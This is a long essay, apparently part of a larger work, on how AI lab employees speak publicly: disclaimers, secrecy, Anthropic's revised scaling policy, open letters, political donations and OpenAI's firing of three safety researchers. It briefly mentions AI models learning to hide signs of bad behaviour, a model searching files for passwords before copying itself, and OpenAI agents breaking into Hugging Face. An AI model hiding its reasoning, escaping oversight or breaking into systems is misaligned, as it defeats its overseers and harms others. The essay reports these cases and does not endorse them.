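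Suspicious readers sometimes prompt companies to disclose more. In 2025, Greenblatt pointed out that Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not say whether the company trained its models against their written reasoning, a practice that can teach a model to hide signs of bad behaviour. He took the omission as some evidence that Anthropic did so, and argued that companies should "feel some heat" for leaving out important facts. Anthropic clarified the matter in its report on the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Greenblatt thanked the company. He had called his inference naive and tentative, which made it easier for Anthropic to answer than an accusation would have been.

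Audiences can also trust insiders too much, especially about other companies. Greenblatt heard from a source he considered credible that when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, its employees believed the other leading labs had already worked out similar methods. In fact, those labs were substantially behind. This account is second-hand, but the mistake is plausible because every lab keeps its methods secret. An OpenAI employee who said at the time that the other leading labs already had this technology would have been sincere but wrong, and listeners would have had good reason to believe the claim.

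### Is the company's plan the real problem?

In 2024, Zac Hatfield-Dodds described public writing as "absolutely exhausting", for much the same reasons as Marks. Adam Scholl, a LessWrong commenter, guessed instead that the stress came mostly from Anthropic's plan being "in fact so hard to defend". As Scholl saw it, the company was trying to build a mind vastly smarter than any human, and intended to keep this safe through "periodic vibe checks" of whether its staff felt alarmed yet. He thought employees would find it less stressful to reassure people if the company had more reassuring things to say.

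Several readers called this a caricature. A site moderator thought it unfair but saw a little truth in it, and Scholl then defended it in more detail. He wrote that nobody understands AI models well enough to check directly for the most worrying abilities, so testers look for rough precursors. For example, they may test whether a model can search files for passwords, which it might need to do before it could copy itself and survive without human help. Someone must then judge how worrying the result is. Scholl considered Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) so full of caveats that the company's response would depend on judgement too. He granted that the process was more involved than an ordinary vibe check, but thought its conclusions would be about as reliable.

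One commenter replied that Scholl's explanation sounded more like an insult than a serious psychological model. The commenter argued that anyone who tries to be as careful as Hatfield-Dodds will find public communication stressful, and that a large audience nearly always includes someone who adopts an absurd misreading. On this view, the stress has almost nothing to do with the quality of the company's plan.

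Another commenter thought a company's behaviour has a lot to do with how openly its staff can speak. Staff at a responsible company have responsible things to talk about, the commenter argued, while staff without such material have to be vague, which most people find more tiring than being honest. Because critics cannot twist every success into a scandal, the commenter saw staff's inability to discuss Anthropic's work without someone making the company look bad as "rather strong Bayesian evidence" of bad behaviour.

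Ben Pace partly agreed with each side. He accepted that people with a good case will still suffer if they have promised to keep parts of it secret. But he argued that someone publicly accused of theft has a much worse time if they really stole the money, partly because an innocent person can show the financial records.

Lab employees often can't share the evidence that would answer their critics, so critics' success in making a lab look bad is weaker evidence that the lab is careless. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, and critics manage to make a careless lab look bad 90 percent of the time. If a careful lab can publish its evidence, critics might succeed against it only 20 percent of the time, and a successful attack should raise the observer's estimate that the lab is careless from 50 to 82 percent. But if a careful lab keeps its evidence secret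 and critics succeed against it 70 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 56 percent. A lab that keeps its evidence secret can complain that it is unfair to judge it by its critics' success, but its secrecy also makes it harder for observers to tell it apart from a careless lab.

Evidence from several sources could help distinguish the two explanations. If Scholl is right, employees who openly share the critics' fears should find it much easier to speak, because they don't have to defend the plan. Marks is one, and some of the difficulties he listed, such as lack of time and rudeness in technical threads, have nothing to do with defending it. This counts against the strongest version of Scholl's claim. But Marks also found questions about Anthropic's future conduct especially tricky, which both explanations predict.

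Comparing how long the same employees spend on statements about different subjects that involve equally sensitive secrets would be more informative. If a post about release decisions took them far longer than one about a confidential research method, secrecy alone could not explain the difference. Changes in company policy offer another test. When Anthropic weakened its safety pledges in February 2026, its staff had a harder policy to defend, but their basic duty to keep secrets remained. If Scholl's explanation is right, they would have found public discussion more stressful afterwards. Studying people in other secretive jobs with less controversial aims could also show how much strain comes from confidentiality itself. The policy worker who supported Hatfield-Dodds thought a great deal of it did. No one seems to have collected any of this evidence systematically.

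Both explanations are probably partly right. Secrecy and limited time make even a strong case hard to present, and staff with a weak case have less to say even after making the effort.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

Hatfield-Dodds had also complained that if staff misremember something, or readers misinterpret what they say, people treat them as liars. When someone asked for examples, another commenter suggested the argument over whether Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Such a promise would matter because each lab that releases a better model pushes its competitors to move faster.

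The alleged promise came from private conversations. The writer Gwern Branwen reported a long discussion with Dario Amodei in late October 2022, before Anthropic had released a model. He came away believing that the company would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to move first. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the major early investor Dustin Moskovitz similarly understood there to be a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." A critic of the company later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive at the crypto exchange FTX, which had also invested in Anthropic, believed the same.

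Anthropic's public statements were weaker. The company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude publicly once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic was describing its handling of one model, without saying what it would do with the next.

In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised it as better than its competitors' models, which surprised many people who followed the company. In *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a discussion thread about the launch, one commenter argued that either Claude 3 was not better and the advertising was wrong, or it was better and Anthropic had misled people into expecting restraint. But the commenter didn't know of the company ever publicly promising to stay behind its competitors.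 The belief that it would stay behind had spread mostly by word of mouth, helped by vague remarks from Amodei.

Evan Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, replied that he had never understood its strategy that way. He remembered something "more amorphous", in which the company would think carefully about when to release models and advance their abilities for the sake of safety research. At a social event, other employees told a LessWrong writer that the idea had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have described the company's priorities a couple of years earlier. Another commenter thought people had confused staying *on* the frontier with staying behind it.

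These accounts can all be honest. Amodei might have described his current plan while his listeners heard a promise. He might have made a promise and later changed his mind, or chosen words to reassure them without binding the company. Two people as different as Moskovitz and Gwern are unlikely to have invented the same policy independently, so Amodei probably said something close to it. But without a recording or notes, outsiders cannot tell whether he presented it as a plan or a commitment. Hubinger's memory is good evidence of what Hubinger understood, but he was not reporting on those two conversations.

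Anthropic's early behaviour does not settle the matter either. Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, but that could be because Anthropic was deliberately holding back or because it was behind.

Anthropic could have corrected the misunderstanding without revealing any secrets. One sentence on whether it intended to release the world's best model would have been enough, and people asked for one. Several months after the Claude 3 launch, the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* post acknowledged there had been no "hard public commitment" but called it disappointing that the company had still not clarified its position. A defender said he did not blame Anthropic for its silence, because people treated the information it did release so adversarially. A critic suspected the silence was deliberate, because engineers who worry about safety would rather join a company that isn't racing.

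Nobody has proved that motive, but Anthropic could have benefited from the belief whether or not anyone intended it. People who had invested or chosen a job because of that belief deserved a clear answer. Individual employees could say what they had understood, as Hubinger did, but only Amodei could say what he had told Moskovitz.

### Statements about a policy that later changed

In his reply about Claude 3, Hubinger offered the RSP as a clearer guide to Anthropic's strategy. In his summary, Anthropic would write commitments to ensure that it played no part in causing a catastrophe, then "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP." Scaling here means training larger and more capable models.

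This was a reasonable description in March 2024. Anthropic had published the policy in September 2023. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from May 2025, calls it the first framework of its kind. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more capable, and its toughest provision committed Anthropic to pause if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe.

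Staff had good reason to cite the RSP, since it was public and they could discuss it without revealing anything confidential. When a critic asked Anthropic to describe the worst that AI could plausibly do, Hatfield-Dodds pointed to a passage in the RSP about threats to humanity's survival. But when many employees rely on the same document, a revision can make all their earlier statements about it outdated at once.

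Anthropic had already made smaller changes to its policy before 2026. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter rules at higher levels. In May 2025, about a week before announcing that it was applying its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed them so that its security no longer had to withstand theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights" (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was not sure the change was minor, because outsiders did not know how many employees had such access. He also objected to the company "quietly lowering the bar" just before it had to meet the requirement.

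The May 2025 article made a similar complaint about Anthropic's promise to define the ASL-4 rules before training an ASL-3 model. The promise had changed, but Anthropic's page listing the policy's revisions did not highlight this. A note added to the article after publication acknowledged that a marked-up document linked from the page did discuss the change. An employee who relied on the page alone could easily have continued to describe the old promise in good faith.

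Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the automatic pledge to pause. Anthropic would now pause only if it judged that it was leading the race. The new version also introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a hostile opinion piece, argues that the old pledge was the only commitment that truly bound the company. Saying that nothing was left is an exaggeration, because the new version kept safeguards against biological and chemical weapons.

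Anthropic can still make Hubinger's claim that it scales and deploys only within the confines of its policy, because it has changed the policy. But anyone who read his statement in 2024 would probably have understood those confines as fixed limits that might one day stop the company, and that reading became much less accurate in 2026. He also said the commitments would *ensure* Anthropic did not contribute to catastrophe, which is harder to reconcile with a policy that lets it continue without adequate safeguards when a competitor is level or ahead.

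Some readers had never believed in the pledge. In the 2025 discussion, one commenter called such policies toothless and expected companies to rewrite them whenever they got in the way. Greenblatt answered that Anthropic's employees did not see the RSP as mere public relations, and he guessed that Amodei didn't either. But he thought the company would end up doing whatever its leaders considered best. Among the ways he listed that it might do so was loosening the policy substantially and citing other developers' worse precautions, as the policy allowed. Version 3.0 closely resembles that forecast. An outsider who read the escape clauses carefully therefore predicted the policy's future better than someone who trusted staff descriptions of its purpose.

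People still disagree about how harshly to judge such reversals. When a critic published a long list of promises that he said Anthropic had broken, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who disclosed that most of his wealth is in OpenAI shares, objected that the critic had not considered how far the company's leaders had simply changed their minds. Another commenter replied that motives were irrelevant, because the public needed to know whether the company would keep its commitments when it had a reason not to, and a commitment is broken whether the company lied or sincerely changed its mind. The commenter is right about what people should expect from Anthropic in future. Whether an employee lied in 2024, though, depends on what the employee knew then, and nothing suggests that Hubinger knew the pledge would disappear.

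Correcting old statements was easy once the new version was public. An employee could add a dated note to a 2024 comment and link to both versions. Correcting them would have been much harder in the weeks before, when some staff presumably knew about the change but could not reveal it. Any of them who cited the pledge in January would have said something accurate but seriously misleading.

### The Erdős problems

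Statements can also go badly wrong when no secret is involved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed hundreds of problems, some of which have remained unsolved for decades.

Weil was passing on news from a colleague, Mark Sellke, who had written more carefully that GPT-5 helped find solutions to problems "listed as open". The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called Weil's version "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom explained that he marks a problem as open when he does not know of a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed.

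Finding a solution can mean working it out or looking it up. Sellke's phrase allowed both meanings, but when Weil changed "listed as open" to "previously unsolved", readers concluded that the model had produced ten new proofs. Its actual work was still useful. Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher who had promoted the results, conceded that GPT-5 had found only solutions in the existing literature, but pointed out that searching it is hard. Weil deleted his post.

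The correction came within days because the evidence was public. Bloom knew what his own list meant, anyone could read the papers, and OpenAI had no secret to protect. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, a competitor, called the mistake embarrassing. Later models did solve some of the open problems on Bloom's list, so the episode is a poor guide to what AI can do in mathematics. If Weil had made the same mistake about an unpublished result, only his colleagues could have noticed, and they might have needed permission to say so.

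## Personal speech and company speech

Lab employees use the disclaimer "speaking only for myself" to stop readers from mistaking an opinion for an official statement. Adding it would not have saved Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems, because he was wrong about what GPT-5 had done.

### What a disclaimer changes

Suppose an engineer at a lab writes, "Speaking only for myself, I think governments should license the largest training runs." If a journalist reports that the lab favours licensing, the engineer can point to the disclaimer and ask for a correction. The company can truthfully say it has taken no position, and colleagues who dislike the idea don't have to defend it.

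The disclaimer does not loosen the engineer's confidentiality agreement, because revealing a secret in a personal capacity exposes it just as much. Non-disparagement clauses also cover personal opinions. A clause limited to official statements would be almost pointless, since companies rarely criticise themselves through official channels.

The engineer also can't set aside what they know from work. If unpublished test results have shaped their view of licensing, that view is better informed than an outsider's, and readers are right to give it extra weight. Readers may also want to discount it, because the engineer's salary depends on the company.

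Some employees therefore disclose their stake in the subject as well as saying that they speak for themselves. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works at OpenAI, called himself "obviously biased as a member of OpenAI's alignment team" in a comment about whether safety researchers should work at frontier labs. He then gave advice that he said he had believed for a very long time. This disclosure is more useful than a bare disclaimer because readers know which direction of bias to correct for. He also wrote that safety staff at OpenAI did not feel at all disempowered, but that he would not try to defend this claim and did not expect outsiders to take the company's word for it. That claim described conditions inside OpenAI, so calling it a personal view would not have changed much.

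Disclaimers are also easily separated from the comments they cover. An employee may include one in the first comment of a discussion but find it tedious to repeat, and someone may then quote a later comment without it. Some employees never use disclaimers because they think people rarely speak for their employer outside big announcements. That is usually true, but readers don't always assume it, especially about senior staff.

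### Rank and subject

A junior engineer who posts an argument about alignment theory barely needs a disclaimer. Few readers expect a company to have an official position on whether a proof about idealised agents applies to real models, and nobody expects a junior engineer to announce one. The engineer's main concern is still confidentiality, for instance if they find the proof convincing because of an unpublished experiment.

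A disclaimer covers less of what readers care about when a safety lead writes about their own company. In September 2026, Samuel Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity when he backed Jacob Coxon's warning. He then wrote, as Fortune quotes him, that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction." Readers take this claim about other people's beliefs seriously because Marks works with some of those people, and the disclaimer gives readers no reason to discount it.

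In his post that month, Evan Hubinger spoke partly for the company and partly for himself. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" but introduced his probability estimate with "I personally think". He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and is not clearly on track to get one. Since Hubinger leads the company's alignment science, he would almost certainly know if it had one. A disclaimer on his statement about the plan might make it more believable, because readers would assume that no press officer had softened it.

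A disclaimer protects founders and chief executives least, especially when they talk about politics. They help decide what the company will lobby for, so their private opinions are a good guide to its future conduct. Sam Altman told a podcast in summer 2026 that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It hardly matters whether he meant this as an individual, because OpenAI took a similar position as a company that July.

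### Avital Balwit's essay

Avital Balwit was chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive when she published *My Last Five Years of Work* in the magazine Palladium in 2024. She wrote that advances in AI might make the next five years her last in work. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Avital Balwit*, the magazine identified her by her job, and she wrote in her personal capacity.

Readers probably paid more attention to the forecast because of Balwit's job. Printing her title encouraged them to connect the essay with Anthropic, which the disclaimer was meant to prevent. Anyone citing the essay as evidence about Anthropic therefore has to be careful about what it is evidence for.

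"Anthropic expects most work to disappear within five years" would misquote Balwit's essay, because she was writing for herself and describing a possibility rather than a deadline. A writer could accurately say that a close aide to Anthropic's chief executive took this possibility seriously in 2024. The writer could also reasonably guess that the company's leaders had discussed it, as long as the guess is presented as one. The fact that the essay was personal is enough reason to reject the misquotation but only a partial reason to reject the guess, because working beside the chief executive probably influenced what Balwit thought.

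A writer who quotes an employee's essay instead of the company's published view is choosing weaker evidence of the company's position. If the company hasn't published a view, personal essays by well-placed staff may be the best evidence outsiders have, and a writer who quotes a forecast from one should also quote any disclaimer.

### Political donations at OpenAI

OpenAI has stated its position on political activity more explicitly than on other personal speech. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), the company wrote that employees are free to donate to or advise candidates, campaigns and political organisations in their personal capacities, and that when they do, "they speak for themselves and not OpenAI."

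OpenAI applied this to its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman. He and his wife, Anna, had supported Leading the Future, a political network. The network opposes AI rules it believes would stifle innovation but says it supports federal regulation. OpenAI wrote that it did not direct the network or have any view into its operations, and that no outside political group represented the company. OpenAI had made no donations of its own to candidates or to super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections.

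Some employees had already pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about Leading the Future at a meeting in May, according to Fearn (2026) in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Her article draws partly on earlier reporting by WIRED. Seven current employees had also given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports tighter safety rules and exists partly to counter Brockman's network.

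Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that money. He told WIRED that his four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable. He also gave at least $228,000 to another super PAC and three candidates. Gabriel Wu's $5,000 donation appears in a federal filing. In July, the evidence that Julie Steele, Jason Wolfe and at least three others had donated was Guardrails Alliance's statement to WIRED.

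The Brockmans had each given $12.5 million to Leading the Future's main super PAC, so together they outspent the seven employees by more than a hundred to one. The two sides opposed each other in the New York congressional primary of Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him. Cerón Uribe donated to Bores and to a super PAC that supported him. Bores narrowly lost the primary.

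OpenAI's rule treats a president and a research engineer alike, but it is much easier to believe about the engineer. Few people would mistake Cerón Uribe's donations for company policy, even though federal filings list each donor's employer without any disclaimer. Brockman helps run a company that would benefit if his network defeated stricter rules. Even if he sincerely gave the money as a private citizen, a lawmaker could reasonably ask whether he argues for the same policies at work.

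The company conceded that personal donations "can raise questions about what OpenAI believes", and asked people to judge its policy views by what it says and does publicly. Those public statements and actions are a fair guide to its official position, but they are less useful for predicting what its leaders will do when that position comes under pressure. Bruce Freed, whose organisation campaigns for more disclosure of corporate political spending, told Inc. that boards should consider the reputational consequences when an executive's political activity overlaps with the company's business or regulatory interests.

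Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, thought the employees' donations suggested they felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders." She is probably right about political giving, but employees can donate without giving an interview or revealing anything about OpenAI's models. In its June statement, OpenAI addressed taking part in politics but did not mention employees who criticise a product launch on a podcast or describe a safety problem on a blog.

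### Dissent at work and in public

In 2025, an OpenAI researcher called Leo, almost certainly Leo Gao, commented on the LessWrong post that urged lab employees to call for a ban on building artificial general intelligence. He wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe seemed really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. Another OpenAI employee replied that he did not support a ban or a pause but supported Leo speaking his mind. He thought it important for labs to have a culture in which employees feel free to speak about such issues. When asked to explain, he confirmed that this included employees who favoured the policies he opposed.

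The second employee was probably Barak, because the employee mentioned planning to review the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Barak published a "non-review" of it on the same site on 28 September 2025. This evidence is circumstantial, since other people at OpenAI could have been planning to review a much-discussed book.

Whoever wrote it, the comment is a good example of defending a colleague's freedom to speak without sharing the colleague's opinion. It is poor evidence of OpenAI's rules, because the commenter was describing the culture he wanted, and a researcher on the alignment team can't promise how the communications staff or the chief executive will react.

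Tolerating an argument inside the company is also different from allowing employees to make it in public. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion, who worked on making models more capable, thought that a decades-long global moratorium on AI progress would be a substantial improvement on the current situation. The employee regularly expressed such views inside the company and found that this caused few social problems, but did not expect the same to be true at other labs. The comment shows that Anthropic tolerated at least one strong dissenter at work. It is also some evidence about public speech, because the employee was writing in public, though a forum comment is far less visible than a newspaper interview.

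Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recommended that employees who want to persuade their colleagues write an internal memo or share alarming examples in popular internal channels, because these were unlikely to cause bad press. He feared that prominent public statements could lead senior managers to see safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers. Another commenter could not imagine a company's leaders listening to employees in a crisis if the company punished employees for telling the truth in public.

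OpenAI's experience with Leading the Future somewhat supports Nanda's view. Staff questioned Lehane in May, and the company published its statement on 1 June. The questions may well have prompted the statement, but Fearn reports only the order of events. The employees who cared most did not rely on internal pressure alone, since they were also funding the other side.

Employees may keep quiet in public even when no rule requires it. A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind recalled being vaguely afraid to speak publicly while at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind, though in hindsight there was often nothing concrete to fear. Even when, at one point, this person hardly cared about staying at OpenAI, they were still scared of making people angry enough to fire them. A company that wants its staff to speak freely may therefore have to tell them so explicitly and repeatedly.

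### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The statement that lab employees published in July 2026 depended for its weight on where they worked. They signed as "employees of frontier AI companies", and the website listed an employer beside each name. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that staff from smaller labs such as Thinking Machines and Inherent also signed. The signatories argued that companies may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the US government to prepare for a slowdown through an international effort, not to start one.

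A few signatories tried to separate their views from their employers'. In the copy of the list saved by akrolsmir, Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that she had signed in a personal capacity. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta ended his comment with what he called a "typical disclaimer", that his opinion was his own and the company was not accountable for it. Most of the 70 people who commented included no such disclaimer.

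Jason Wolfe of OpenAI separated personal and company speech more helpfully, so readers could tell OpenAI's position from what he added. He first restated OpenAI's public position that humans should remain in control of AI development and that democratic processes should determine its pace. He strongly agreed with this, then added his own proposals, such as more transparency about how labs train models and use them internally. According to Guardrails Alliance, he also gave money to oppose the network that OpenAI's president supports, so his endorsement of the company's public position did not extend to everything its leaders did.

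The comments are also good evidence that staff at the same company do not all share one view. Five employees who supported the same request disagreed about the pace and risks of AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the pace was dangerous yet, but his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's course "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making catastrophic risks more likely. At OpenAI, Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

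In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praised the letter's organisers for asking only for preparation and not spelling out the full danger, since this let people with different beliefs sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the letter still understated the danger. He suspected that ordinary readers would take "emerging risks" to mean problems like models breaking out of test environments, while some signatories meant machines replacing humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was the right choice. The ambiguity probably attracted more signatures but made each one less informative.

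Barak signed too. If he did write the 2025 comment, signing was consistent with it, because someone can oppose a pause and still want governments to be able to arrange one. Nanda, who also signed, had said in the 2025 discussion that he would be pretty shocked if more than 50 lab employees publicly asked governments to shut everyone down, including their own employers. The 2026 letter does not refute that prediction, because its request was much milder.

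Staff who signed in a personal capacity were still bound by confidentiality. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month and that this had significantly sped up its progress. Coming from someone in his position, this was inside information about the speed of a leading lab. It probably revealed little, because Anthropic had published research on the same subject a month earlier.

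Anthropic and OpenAI responded as companies within about a day. Anthropic wrote, "We support this petition, signed by our CEO, several co-founders, and senior staff." OpenAI wrote that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that the company hoped to help develop the tools for doing so. thezvi counts both statements as endorsements, but the OpenAI passage thezvi quotes supports the letter's aim without mentioning the letter.

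The endorsements made an opinion that employees had expressed for themselves company policy too, so their disclaimers mattered much less. They also make the letter a weak test of how freely staff can disagree with their employers, because an Anthropic engineer took little risk by signing a statement that Dario Amodei had signed. thezvi mentions no endorsement from Google or Meta, so signatures from their staff are somewhat better evidence, although those signers included Meta AI's chief scientist and Google's vice-president for AI safety.

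Another open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, was a harder test because its signers were publicly urging their own employers to turn down a powerful customer. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

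### What is known about each lab

Outsiders know more about what lab employees have done than about what the rules allow. One of the few statements from an Anthropic leader is the co-founder's 2024 reply about non-disparagement agreements, in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* on LessWrong. The table combines such statements with contract terms and events described earlier. "Unknown" means no public evidence has turned up, though the company may well have an internal rule.

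| Lab | Written rule found | Stated norm | Observed practice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ban on unauthorised disclosure, including to the media; rule on personal opinions unknown | Staff who act politically speak for themselves | 330 signed the July letter; seven funded a group opposing their president's network | Raising Concerns Policy; OpenAI; akrolsmir; Fearn |
| Anthropic | General rule unknown; Joe Carlsmith needs sign-off only for writing about his own work there | Non-disparagement terms conflict with the mission | 533 signed; two team leaders publicly backed Coxon's warning | Carlsmith's announcement; Habryka; akrolsmir; Fortune |
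| Google DeepMind | Lifetime non-disparagement clause in some British contracts; rule on personal opinions unknown | Unknown | 191 signed across Google; Google staff publicly opposed Pentagon demands | Clause published by Andreas Kirsch; akrolsmir; Engadget |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | 62 signed, at least one with a disclaimer | akrolsmir |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Conspicuously missing from the July letter | thezvi |

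The number of signatures from each lab is not a measure of how much public commentary the lab tolerates. thezvi quotes Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8 percent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Trask divided slightly later signature counts by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. The Google DeepMind figure is particularly rough because some of the Google signatories work elsewhere in the company, such as a security chief at Google Cloud.

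Even accurate percentages of staff who signed would reflect more than a lab's rules on public speech. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI risk, and its chief executive had signed, so a high share there is unsurprising whatever its rules. Employees at another lab who didn't sign may have been afraid, disagreed with the letter, or not received it before it came out. No public evidence shows which of these explanations applies to xAI.

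Almost a quarter of the signers on the list in akrolsmir's copy withheld their names from the public, although the request was mild and some of the most senior people in the industry had made it openly. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online, and others may not have trusted their employer to treat the signature as personal.

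## Dismissals and their effect on those who remain

Employees deciding whether to sign a letter or publish a post learn more from seeing which colleagues get into trouble, and why, than from their contracts, which describe confidential information too broadly to be much help.

Suppose a lab fires an engineer and explains that he sent unpublished test results to a journalist. His colleagues know not to do that and can otherwise carry on as before. If the lab says only that he broke its trust, they have to guess what he did wrong. Perhaps he had criticised a product launch on X, talked regularly with an outside evaluator and argued with a vice-president. A cautious colleague may stop doing all of these, even if none of them led to the firing.

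### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 September 2026, the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones.

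Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the three employees' Signal chats with him. Some of the three had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous 2 p.m. meetings and fired them, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

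Korbak had a professional reason to talk to Greenblatt. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR investigate and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He received no details or written explanation. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He later told the Journal that OpenAI's complaint concerned "unsanctioned channels". He had used both Signal and OpenAI's internal Slack.

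The three set out their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak worked on it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. He believes the real reason OpenAI fired him was that he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

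Balesni was working on an agreement between AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. He says he removed sensitive details from what he shared, checked with his managers, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives who seemed to support it.

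Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She could not remove it herself, and the executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. In September, she says, she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported it to the executive within minutes and told nobody else what it contained.

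### OpenAI's explanation

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three unnamed people for violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". On 9 October, the day after the researchers published their letter, its research leaders said in a note that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In the note, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said the decisions had nothing to do with raising concerns or speaking out, and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* later quoted the company as describing a "pattern of misconduct".

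A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said that the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, so its complaint about Wang must concern what she did with the access, or something else entirely. OpenAI has not publicly accused her of passing anything on.

Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings happened at the same time. But an honest leak investigation could produce the same pattern. Investigators might search several people's phones and accounts, find a different violation by each person, and report them all to managers at once. A company that wanted to get rid of three critics could also search until it found violations.

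One way to tell these apart is to find out whether other employees broke the same rules and kept their jobs. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, many of his colleagues presumably used them too. OpenAI has not said how it treated anyone else it questioned.

Even the dismissed researchers are not entirely sure of the motive. CBS News reported that when the letter came out, Balesni said publicly that OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation". After the Journal's investigation, he wrote that part of him hoped the cause was just a badly executed investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

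### Leaking, authorised sharing and public opinion

People arguing about these firings often confuse three different acts. *Leaking* means giving confidential information to someone the company has not authorised to have it, as somebody may have done for The Information's article. *Authorised sharing* means discussing the company's work with an outside expert it has agreed to involve. A *public opinion* need not contain any confidential information. Balesni's post about the risk of human extinction, for example, revealed nothing about OpenAI's models.

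The three deny being The Information's source, and OpenAI has not publicly accused them of it. OpenAI denies punishing them for their opinions. Most of the dispute is therefore about what sharing was authorised, which is hard to judge because a company can give separate permission for the person, the subject and the channel. Korbak had permission to talk to METR, but OpenAI apparently objected to the channel he used.

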